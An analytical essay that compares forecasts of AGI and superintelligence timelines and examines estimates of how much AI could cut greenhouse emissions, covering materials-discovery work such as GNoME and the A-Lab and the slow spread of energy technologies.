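Forecast dates depend most on the choice of milestone. A Nobel-level discovery takes only one success in one field, while AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it has to beat strong professionals in every office job, from accounting to teaching. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect to automate a single occupation, their own AI research, with no humans involved in 2027 or 2028. Mowshowitz also separates the date when a system exists from the date when it affects the physical world. Emissions depend on the second date, which almost nobody forecasts.

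Small changes in wording can shift forecasts by decades even when the milestone hardly changes. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents pictured nurses and judges when asked about occupations, but things a computer might plausibly do when asked about tasks. With a 69-year gap between answers to nearly the same question, neither date is very reliable, even to within a decade or two.

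The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found a subtler problem in an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute had reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In fact it had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then

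0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

This expert should answer 36 percent to the question as written, despite believing 23 percent. Nobody knows how many panelists answered it as written, and one admitted to misreading it. The institute corrected its report but defended the format because it can later score the answers for accuracy. Its AGI question has a similar design, so 2050 is the forecast for when most of the panel will accept that AGI exists. AGI could arrive years earlier if experts keep arguing about whether it has.

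Different groups also give different answers to identical questions. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, participants at conferences on AGI gave a 90 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 50 percent. People who attend a conference on AGI mostly believe already that AGI is worth working on. Anthropic's staff have a similar bias and a financial interest, but they also see what the newest models can do. Sacher and colleagues found that 59 percent of Anthropic's staff say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of US adults who use AI at work. Both groups link AI taking over their own work to higher unemployment in much the same way, so they probably disagree more about AI than about economics.

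The date of a poll matters more than usual in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its poll in May, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's median date would probably be earlier today, though perhaps not by much. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and 74 percent of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times changed their rating by no more than one point. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, revised its dates substantially within three months.

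Forecasters who extend recent trends tend to get earlier dates than those who expect bottlenecks. To get a date from a trend, they have to decide what level it must reach. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which is closer to what they want to predict but relies partly on engineers' own estimates. Forecasters who expect bottlenecks have to judge which obstacle will delay progress and for how long.

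### A false conflict and a real one

Ninety-one percent of Anthropic's staff expect a Nobel-level discovery to be within AI's reach by 2030, while the median forecast for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is 2050. A person could consistently believe both, because an AI system might find a new class of superconductor in 2029 and still be worse than a good lawyer, editor or project manager twenty years later. The experts expect AI to do well in mathematics long before it masters all office work.

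The AI Futures Project and Erdil really do disagree. The project's forecasters all see at least a 35 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Erdil gives about 20 percent to nearly the same event before 2029. Since a later deadline can only raise the probability, even the project's most cautious forecaster thinks the event much more likely than Erdil does. Erdil's version requires an intelligence explosion, and the project's assumes that nobody slows development, but neither condition explains a gap this large.

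Both sides gave their forecasts in November, so outdated information doesn't explain the gap either. The project expects automated researchers to speed up their own work. Erdil has argued for years that extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve little without more computing power and more experience of real work. One of these views will look clearly wrong fairly soon. Erdil will have had the better argument if, at the end of 2028, AI research is still moving at about twice its old pace and humans are choosing the experiments.

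### How well forecasters have done

Early forecasts predicted human-level AI far too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About 18 percent expected AI with adult human intelligence by 1992, according to the results Müller and Bostrom reprint.

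More recent forecasts have often underestimated the speed of AI progress, especially in mathematics and programming. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level that month. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark results also outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations in late 2025.

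*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent in the first year. A few weeks ago, a year after that report, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is consistent with the 60 percent forecast, but most of the panel must have expected to wait much longer.

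The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their scenario predicted, and they raised the figure to 75 percent in July. Most of that score came from measures such as test results and data centre construction. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to the speed of research, on which the whole scenario depends, was only 17 percent of what was predicted. By November the project estimated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. The change probably reflects both a real increase in AI's usefulness to researchers and a difference in what the two estimates measure, since the February figure predates METR's visit to Anthropic.

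Forecasters at Redwood Research have also reversed themselves. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of full automation of AI research before 2028, because progress that year had not been unusually fast. A later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, moved toward earlier automation. Its writer had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long.

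A good record is some reason to take a forecaster seriously. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. That praise comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027. The story also covered years of fairly steady growth, which are easier to predict than a change in the rate of growth.

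Another reason for caution, which Müller and Bostrom mention, is that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. Their respondents chose a date about 28 years away, while Grace and colleagues' respondents and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts in 2026 chose dates 24 years away. The definitions differ, so this could be coincidence. But AI improved enormously between the first and last of these polls while the predicted wait barely changed, which suggests that experts answer "in 25 years" partly because they don't know.

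### Forecasts that treat the future as settled

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object to how such forecasts treat history. They argue that people who expect AI to transform the world and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about how technological change works over the long run, a subject on which technical experts have no special authority.

Their best example is the American historian Henry Adams. He derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, extended it to human thought, and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His data and the trend were real, but he wrongly assumed that the trend would continue and that coal could represent everything else. Forecasters who extend a curve of software tasks to all intellectual work take a similar risk, though they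 are measuring a thinking skill and extending the curve by only a few years rather than more than a century.

Fisher and Severini separate a strong version of the belief, in which transformation is certain, from a weaker one, in which it is likely if trends hold and superintelligence is possible at all. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge held the strong version in 1983, when he was more certain of the outcome than of how it would come about. The AI Futures Project's forecasts fit the weaker version, since they are probabilities and assume no deliberate slowdown, though the project calls for one. Yet the full title of its November update says it "looks like" the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all". Press reports simplify further. Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, ran in Defense One under a headline saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next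 year", which would be true even if the chance were one in twenty.

The objection is strongest when applied to competition. Vinge later argued that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligence first, and Fisher and Severini reply that believing this creates the pressure it describes. A company that is sure its rival will have superintelligence in 2028 has a reason to hurry, which makes 2028 more likely. A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true, if it alarms governments enough to slow development. Unlike the date of an eclipse, the date of superintelligence can therefore change in response to forecasts.

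## An estimate of what existing kinds of AI could cut by 2035

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing kinds of AI, if widely used, could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035, or 5 to 9 percent of the world's 2025 emissions. Nobody can measure how much a superintelligence would cut. Stern led the British government's 2006 review of the costs of climate change, and six of the paper's eight authors work at Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy.

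They studied three sectors that together cause nearly half of global emissions: power generation, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles such as cars. For each sector, they compared 2035 with and without AI's help. They called the version without AI "business as usual", which is a little misleading. It follows a scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, in which countries keep the climate pledges they have announced. The savings from AI therefore come on top of cuts that countries have promised but are not yet on course to make.

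### From ratings to market shares

New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Sales grow slowly while the product is expensive or unfamiliar, quickly once it reaches the mass market, and slowly again as the last buyers switch. Stern and colleagues used the history of similar technologies to draw such a curve for each sector.

To decide how far along the curve a product will be in 2035, they rate its affordability (its price compared with the alternative), attractiveness (how well it works and how much people like it) and accessibility (how easily people can get it). Each rating is one of five colours, scored from −2 for dark red to +2 for dark green. They combine the three numbers into one score, using weights that differ by sector. An optimisation program produced several possible sets of weights from the 2023 ratings, and they chose the set that gave the most weight to whichever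 condition experts thought mattered most, such as affordability for power.

Suppose, with invented weights, that affordability and attractiveness count for 0.4 each and accessibility for 0.2. A meat substitute that is rather expensive (−1), not very tasty (−1) and fairly easy to buy (+1) scores

0.4 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6.

If AI helps chemists find proteins with a better taste and texture, attractiveness might rise to +1 and the score to 0.2. If the product also became as cheap as meat, affordability might rise to 0 and the score to 0.6. Each of the three conditions can have one of five colours, which gives 125 combinations, and the S-curve assigns a market share to each.

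On a standard S-curve, the same improvement that takes one product from 10 to 25 percent of its market would take another only from 1 to 3 percent, and a third from 90 to 96 percent. AI therefore makes the most difference to products close to a breakthrough.

Stern and colleagues decide how much AI improves a product when they choose its new colours, and the model only converts those colours into a market share. The colours are also a coarse measure, because ratings can only move in whole steps. Two experts who disagreed by one step about the taste of a future meat substitute could get very different estimates of emissions savings.

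They also estimate efficiency gains for power (more electricity from the same solar panels and wind turbines) and for shared cars (fewer kilometres driven for the same number of trips).

### What each sector contributes

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (GtCO2e) | What AI changes | Saving in 2035 (GtCO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | More output from solar and wind | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Tastier and cheaper substitutes | 0.9–3.0 |
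| Light road vehicles | 3.2 | Shared trips, more electric cars | 0.5–0.6 |
| Total | 27.2 | | 3.2–5.4 |

Meat and dairy substitutes make up 28 percent of the lower total and 56 percent of the upper one, and they account for 2.1 of the 2.2 Gt difference between the two totals. The range therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about what people will eat and allows very little for uncertainty about power or cars.

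Most of the saving from cars comes from sharing, which cuts about 0.4 Gt. Cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers raise electric car adoption by 25 to 28 percentage points but save only 0.2 Gt, probably because new cars take many years to replace old ones.

### How meat substitutes save up to 3 Gt

Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to have 8 to 14 percent of the meat and dairy market in 2035. Their first AI scenario assumes better taste and texture. The second, which they call highly ambitious, also assumes that substitutes cost no more than the meat and dairy they replace in every category, from milk to steak. Multiplying the extra market share by the sector's 2023 emissions of 8.7 Gt almost reproduces their estimated emissions cuts.

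| Scenario | Share without AI | Share with AI | Extra share × 8.7 Gt | Published saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, low end | 8% | 18% | 0.87 Gt | 0.9 Gt |
| AI, high end | 14% | 33% | 1.65 Gt | 1.6 Gt |
| Highly ambitious, low end | 8% | 27% | 1.65 Gt | 1.7 Gt |
| Highly ambitious, high end | 14% | 50% | 3.13 Gt | 3.0 Gt |

The match suggests that the calculation includes very few emissions from the substitutes. That is fair for beans and soya but less certain for meat grown from cells in heated steel tanks, because its emissions depend on the energy source.

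The upper figure requires half of the world's meat and dairy to come from substitutes within nine years. In *What is AI's role in the climate transition*, Mattia Romani, a partner at Systemiq, says that AI could replace up to half of meat and dairy consumption. That is a little stronger than the study's claim, in which substitutes reach half of the market but 14 percentage points of that come without AI. If only the first scenario comes true, and not the highly ambitious one, the total for all three sectors is between 3.2 and 4.0 Gt.

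### How 20 percent more wind and solar saves 1.8 Gt

In the power sector, Stern and colleagues assume that AI can raise the load factor of solar and wind by up to 20 percent. The load factor is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. A wind farm with a load factor of 30 percent could reach 36 percent. Better wind forecasts help because they let grid operators switch off fewer turbines.

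They don't spell out the next step in the main text, but round numbers show what it takes. An average megawatt-hour of the world's electricity causes about 0.45 tonnes of CO2. Saving 1.8 Gt then requires

1.8 billion tonnes ÷ 0.45 tonnes = 4 billion megawatt-hours, or 4,000 terawatt-hours (TWh).

If that is a 20 percent gain, solar and wind must already be producing 20,000 TWh, about four times what they produce now. If the extra electricity replaces only coal power, which emits roughly 1 tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they need to be producing only 9,000 TWh. Either way, the world has to build many more panels and turbines before AI can get this much out of them.

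The 20 percent figure looks high. AI can raise output only by recovering what plants now lose through breakdowns, poor settings or orders to switch off. To gain 20 percent, a plant must be losing a sixth of its possible output. Some wind farms on crowded grids lose that much, but a typical solar farm probably loses far less. The figure comes from a paper on wind by America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, and Stern and colleagues apply it to solar too. They also write "up to" 20 percent, but give a single figure for the power saving instead of a range. If the average gain were 10 percent, the power saving would fall to about 0.9 Gt and the total to between 2.3 and 4.5 Gt.

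The study includes a second 20 percent figure that is easy to confuse with this one. DeepMind found that AI could raise the economic value of wind energy by 20 percent, because operators who can promise deliveries in advance rely less on standby power. This makes wind farms more profitable, which may lead to more being built, but it doesn't increase the electricity each turbine produces.

### Omissions that make the estimate too high or too low

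Stern and colleagues compare their estimated savings with emissions of 0.4 to 1.6 GtCO2e a year from the electricity that data centres will use by 2035. The lowest savings estimate is twice the highest data-centre estimate, so the savings would still be larger even if either estimate were wrong by a wide margin. However, the comparison is between potential savings and emissions that will happen unless someone prevents them.

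The estimate also leaves out rebound effects, the extra consumption that follows when something gets cheaper. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars, which could use over 20 percent less fuel through smoother driving and better routes but might draw passengers away from buses and trains. If each kilometre takes 20 percent less fuel and people travel 25 percent further, the saving is zero, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Shared cars, which account for most of the saving in the vehicle sector, carry the same risk. Rebound is a smaller worry for meat substitutes, because there is a limit to how much people can eat.

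The estimate also omits AI that helps companies emit more, for instance by finding oil or making it cheaper to pump. The IEA calculates that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel would add as much to emissions as 20 million cars do. That is probably less than 0.1 Gt a year, so AI would have to lower the price by much more than $10 to cancel savings of 3 Gt or more.

Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings. Systemiq holds the data, and researchers can request them, but Stern and colleagues describe them as too sensitive to publish. This weakens their criticism of earlier industry studies for not disclosing their full methods. The study also has some links to Google. Stern and colleagues thank Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the Google executive James Manyika for their contributions and feedback, and Stern (2024) made an early version of the argument in *Green and intelligent*, a guest post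 on Google's website. A British research council and two foundations funded the study, and the authors declare no competing interests. Nothing suggests that Google influenced the numbers, but publishing the ratings would help to settle whether it did.

Stern and colleagues present the result as a potential reduction and give no probability that the world will achieve it, so a government that counted on 3.2 Gt as a safe minimum would be misreading the study. In a press release from the London School of Economics (LSE), Stern warns that without public policy, the commercial incentives to use AI in these ways may be weak.

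The team replies that its estimate leaves too much out. It covers three sectors, ignores how progress in one sector helps another, and excludes any help AI gives to investors and policymakers. Romani calls the numbers "likely substantial underestimates", and he is right that steel, cement, aviation and heating all use energy that AI could save. But doubling the total to cover the other half of emissions would go too far, because the team chose its three sectors partly for their many promising AI uses. AI would probably cut less per tonne emitted in the omitted sectors.

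### Why other estimates differ

The IEA counted some of the missing sectors and arrived at a smaller number. It estimates that if AI applications that already work in some places spread throughout industry, transport and buildings, they would cut CO2 emissions by 1.4 Gt in 2035, about 4 percent of the energy sector's total. IEA staff writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, put the share at around 5 percent.

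The IEA built its figure from case studies. Heavy industries such as steel save 2 to 6 percent. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* puts the saving at 8 percent of the energy used in light industries such as electronics. In transport, a third of the saving comes from planning lorry journeys better, assuming that 50 to 70 percent of fleets use AI, depending on the country. Software that controls heating and cooling can save about 10 percent of a building's energy, but only in buildings with sensors and control systems, which many homes in poorer countries lack. The IEA sees no momentum towards adoption on this scale and says that rebound effects could cancel the savings.

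A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) measured the potential in energy, estimating that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules (EJ) a year by 2035. That is about as much as Indonesia uses, or 3 percent of the roughly 450 EJ that the world's consumers use today. The method is the same as before, so the new figure does not independently confirm the old one. The report's evidence on why adoption is slow is more useful. Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier, and many regulated utilities earn a return on equipment they buy but not on software that would let them buy less of it.

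Companies that sell AI or advice about it tend to expect larger savings, and sooner. Deloitte's *AI for energy systems* puts the saving at more than 3,700 TWh (13.3 EJ) by 2030, which is almost exactly the IEA's figure but five years earlier. Stern and colleagues cite two older estimates of emissions saved by 2030, one from Microsoft and the consulting firm PwC and one from Google and BCG. Google's sustainability chief repeated the second estimate's figure of 5 to 10 percent in an opinion article.

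| Estimate | Year | Saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | 2035 | 3.2–5.4 GtCO2e | Ratings and adoption curves in three sectors |
| IEA | 2035 | 1.4 Gt CO2 | Case studies extended to industry, transport and buildings |
| Google and BCG | 2030 | 2.6–5.3 GtCO2e (5–10%) | Economic modelling or surveys |
| Microsoft and PwC | 2030 | 1–2.5 GtCO2e (1.5–4%) | Economic modelling or surveys |

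Stern and colleagues' estimate differs from the IEA's mostly because the two count different things. Food and extra output from wind and solar farms make up at least 84 percent of Stern and colleagues' total, and the IEA's 1.4 Gt includes neither. The IEA also counts only CO2, while much of the harm from cattle comes from methane. Its figure covers people using less energy for the same activities, whereas Stern and colleagues also count people switching to different products. The two estimates overlap mainly on cars.

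The IEA's 1.4 Gt can therefore be added to the other study's savings from power and food, for a rough total of 4.1 to 6.2 Gt, or 7 to 11 percent of 2025 emissions. The true total would be somewhat lower, because saving electricity avoids less CO2 once the grid is cleaner.

The industry estimates are harder to compare with the others. Stern and colleagues object that AI providers were involved in both estimates and that models of the whole economy handle changes in complex systems badly. The top of the Google and BCG range nearly matches the top of Stern and colleagues' range, but this is weak support for either because the first is a share of global emissions in 2030 and the second depends largely on meat substitutes in 2035.

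### How much of the gap remains

Even if the AI savings in the study were fully achieved, the three sectors would still emit far too much. Stern and colleagues compare their AI scenario with an ambitious path, which uses the IEA's net-zero scenario for power and cars and a Paris-aligned target for meat and dairy. AI closes 36 percent of the gap between business as usual and that path. They give only this one percentage, although their estimated savings span a wide range. If it is based on the midpoint of 4.3 Gt, the gap is about 12 Gt, and the low and high ends of the range would close 27 and 45 percent of it.

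On a rough comparison, the savings would also cover only a fifth to a third of the UN's estimated shortfall for all sectors, which is 16 GtCO2e in 2035 against the path with the lowest overshoot of 1.5°C. If savings of 5.4 Gt a year lasted from 2035 to 2050 and consisted entirely of CO2, they would avoid about 0.04°C of warming. Some of the savings are methane from cattle, so the true figure would differ and would probably be larger at first. By comparison, keeping emissions level for ten years while waiting for AI would add about 0.2°C.

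These estimates support the claim that AI can help with climate change, but they give little reason to hurry towards superintelligence. Stern and colleagues assume AI in its present form, and the IEA excludes breakthrough discoveries. According to the IEA, the specialised systems that tune factories or forecast wind typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the models behind chatbots, although techniques from the large models do spread to the small ones. Most of these savings depend on people installing and using such systems, which they could start doing now.

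A believer in superintelligence could fairly reply that none of this limits what a far more capable system might do. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have a minimal effect on how quickly countries adopt solar and wind, because both are already cheap and attractive. This suggests that a superintelligence would also do little to speed adoption by inventing an even cheaper solar panel. It could do much more for products that are still worse or more expensive than what they replace, such as meat substitutes.

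## From an AI discovery to lower emissions

A new battery material or CO2 filter can start as a prediction on a computer. Somebody then has to make it in a laboratory, test it in a pilot plant and sell enough of it to replace what people use now. Emissions fall only once that replacement happens, and AI has so far helped most with the early steps.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

Solar cells, battery electrodes and many catalysts consist of crystals, so a longer list of possible crystals might contain better ones. In November 2023 Google DeepMind published a very long list of candidates from GNoME, its system for finding stable crystals. A crystal is stable if no mixture of other materials with the same atoms has lower energy; otherwise it tends to turn into that mixture. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that laboratories had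 found about 20,000 stable crystals over the decades, and that computer searches had raised the total to 48,000.

GNoME generated more than a billion candidate crystals by swapping elements in and out of known ones. A neural network picked out the promising candidates, and a slower physics calculation checked their energy. The results then went back into the network's training data. Over six rounds of this cycle, the share of checked structures that were stable rose from less than 6 percent to more than 80 percent.

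The search produced 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in the older databases. When the team also compared them with each other, 381,000 remained stable. These include 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough for solid batteries, which could be safer and store more energy than batteries with a liquid electrolyte.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, or about 0.2 percent of the 381,000. This shows that the predictions can be right, but not how often they are, since nobody had tried to make most of the rest. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in materials research, also compares millions of predicted structures with only several hundred that laboratories had made.

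Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, the writer said more bluntly that they knew of no new material that had come out of GNoME. Three years without a product would be normal for any new material, but the criticism about usefulness is fair. GNoME searched for stable crystals, which can still be poor conductors, too expensive or impossible to make.

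### The A-Lab and its correction

On the day DeepMind published GNoME, a Berkeley team published an experiment that seemed to show that predicted compounds could readily be made in a laboratory. Its A-Lab makes them without human help. Software trained on published recipes chooses the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mix the powders, heat them and take the product to an X-ray machine, which reveals its crystal structure. If less than half of the product is the target compound, another program chooses a better recipe.

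The team originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, March 2024) concluded that none of the 41 was new.

The most common problem was disorder. Two similar metals in a compound may each have their own positions in the crystal, or they may share positions at random. The database that supplied the targets lists only the ordered version, so a disordered compound that chemists already know can look like a discovery. Leeman and colleagues think this explains two thirds of the claimed successes. They also found the automated X-ray analysis unreliable.

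The Berkeley team later conceded part of this. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They checked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), gives a success rate of 36 out of 57. Some disagreement remains because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* also reports that two of the A-Lab's crystals were already in the main crystal database with the same composition.

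The A-Lab showed that robots can run about 21 such experiments a day, but only 30 percent of its recipes produced their target. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that it clearly failed to make. The researchers made two of those by regrinding the powders and heating them more, which the robots could not do. Max Welling, a co-founder of the materials company CuspAI, told Al Majalla that "recipes are very finicky" and that a small change in humidity can ruin one (*AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future*).

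### Batteries, carbon capture, solar cells and fusion

In 2025 Chibueze Amanchukwu and colleagues at the University of Chicago used AI to choose experiments on electrolytes, the liquids that carry ions through a battery. They wanted one for lithium-metal batteries, which could store far more energy than today's batteries but wear out quickly. Their model started with data on 58 electrolytes and searched a million candidates. The team tested its suggestions in real batteries, fed the results back into the model and repeated the process. After seven rounds, they had four new electrolytes that performed about as well as the best existing ones, which is not enough by itself to bring a new battery to market.

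Capturing CO2 from the air requires a material that binds CO2 but not the far more plentiful water vapour, and that releases the CO2 again without much heat. Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology published Open DAC 2025, a set of nearly 70 million calculations that predict how gases stick to some 15,000 porous materials. The start-up Orbital Materials has gone beyond predictions with an AI-designed filter material, which Amazon agreed in December 2024 to pilot at a data centre.

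According to Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery*, AI may be better at improving known materials than at finding new ones, such as carbon-capture filters, because it struggles to predict beyond its training data. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who worked on both GNoME and the A-Lab, has become more optimistic about AI for materials and co-founded Periodic Labs, which raised the $300 million. If its rival Lila Sciences and similar companies succeed, they "could shorten the discovery process from decades to a few years or less", according to the journalist David Rotman, quoted by MIT News.

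Efforts to improve known materials have produced some good results. In Germany, Christoph Brabec's group built a robot that varied ten production settings for perovskite solar cells, a cheaper alternative to silicon. According to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, the cells reached efficiencies above 23 percent. That is about as efficient as a commercial silicon panel, but panels also have to last 25 years on a roof, and perovskites degrade quickly.

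In fusion, AI helps control plasma, a gas so hot that only magnetic fields can hold it. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a control program in a simulator and used it to steer the 19 magnetic coils of a real reactor in 2022. Two years later, Princeton researchers predicted one type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to prevent it. In October 2025, DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC, a reactor meant to release more energy than it takes to heat the plasma. Besides plasma control, a fusion power plant needs walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to breed its own fuel.

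| Result | What AI did | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME's 528 possible lithium conductors | Predicted stable crystals | Prediction |
| Chicago's four battery electrolytes | Chose what to test next | Laboratory |
| Open DAC 2025 | Speeds up estimates of how gases stick to materials | Prediction |
| Orbital Materials' CO2 filter | Designed the material | Pilot agreed |
| Brabec's perovskite cells | Tuned the production process | Laboratory |
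| Fusion control | Steered magnets, predicted instabilities | Experimental reactors |

None of these is yet a product that cuts emissions. Companies already sell AI that tunes wind farms and factories, but it makes better use of existing technology.

### Why a battery takes longer than a proof

AI has recently proved several famous conjectures in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of the answer. Checking a battery takes much longer. If it charges in two hours and discharges in two, 1,000 cycles take

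1,000 × 4 hours = 4,000 hours, or 167 days.

Researchers can test many batteries at once, but they must wait for a test to finish before using its result to design the next battery.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed scientists who use AI. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the 637 participants said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25 percent had a shorter one.

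Among people who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what the AI produced. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer research questions, which may make breakthroughs less likely.

The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many keen users of AI. But Google sells AI and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much work AI leaves undone. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), by Google DeepMind's policy team, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders. OpenAI's economists found more optimism in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), where 98 percent of the scientists who responded to their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Those scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT research plan, and on average more than half of their scientific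 messages were about reading and writing.

Experiments are easier to automate in clean energy than in medicine. James Zou of Stanford, who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots can do some chemistry experiments but that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Most battery and solar research is closer to the chemistry. Even so, a superintelligence that only produced more ideas would add to the number waiting to be tested in the laboratory. It would have to be much better at choosing which ideas to test than today's models, which are poor at judging research proposals.

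### How long energy technologies take to spread

A technology that has been tested successfully is still far from the market. Robert Gross and colleagues at Imperial College London (2018) found that the energy technologies they studied took between 20 and almost 70 years to get from invention to widespread use.

| Technology | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells, early growth | First practical silicon cell, 1954 | 1% of world electricity, 2015 | 61 |
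| Solar cells, recent growth | 1% of world electricity, 2015 | 7% of world electricity, 2024 | 9 |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Key electrode material, 1980 | One new car in five is electric, 2024 | 44 |
| Nuclear power in France | National building plan, 1974 | About 75% of French electricity, 1990 | 16 |
| Electric cars in Norway | 3% of new cars, 2012 | 89% of new cars, 2024 | 12 |

Most of the delay comes in the slow first part of the S-curve, which AI could shorten. Later growth can be quick, especially where a government pushes it, as France did by building reactors and Norway did by exempting electric cars from heavy taxes. Even then, old equipment still in use slows the transition. In 2024, more than a fifth of new cars worldwide were electric, but only about 4 percent of all cars on the road were.

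If a superintelligence arrived in 2035 and invented something useful on its first day, the invention would be in widespread use in 2055 if it spread as fast as the fastest case in the Imperial College study. In the UN's most ambitious remaining path, CO2 emissions reach net zero by about 2050.

### A superintelligence that repeats old advice

Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, doubts that the lack of an invention is what holds back emissions cuts. In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, a thought experiment for Project Syndicate, Friedman (2026) supposes that superintelligence arrives in 2035, after $15 trillion of investment. People ask it how to live longer and more prosperous lives, and it tells them to decarbonise the economy at once. When they ask how, it replies that they have had the plan since the early 2020s and that it costs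 more than $6 trillion a year.

Friedman concludes that climate change is a "willpower problem" that companies mistake for an information problem. He wants the United States to tax carbon, as Singapore does, and rebuild its power grid rather than wait. China's long-distance lines carry clean power from its rural west to its coastal cities, and Uruguay's grid runs almost entirely on renewables. In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, the Union of Concerned Scientists similarly argues that the technology already exists and that AI cannot fix most of the obstacles between current policy and the targets.

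They are right about electricity and cars, but less so about the rest. In the IEA's 2023 plan for reaching net zero, about 35 percent of the emissions cuts in 2050 come from technologies that were not yet on the market, many of them for steel, cement, ships and aircraft. The share was nearly half in the agency's 2021 plan, so ordinary research was already shrinking it.

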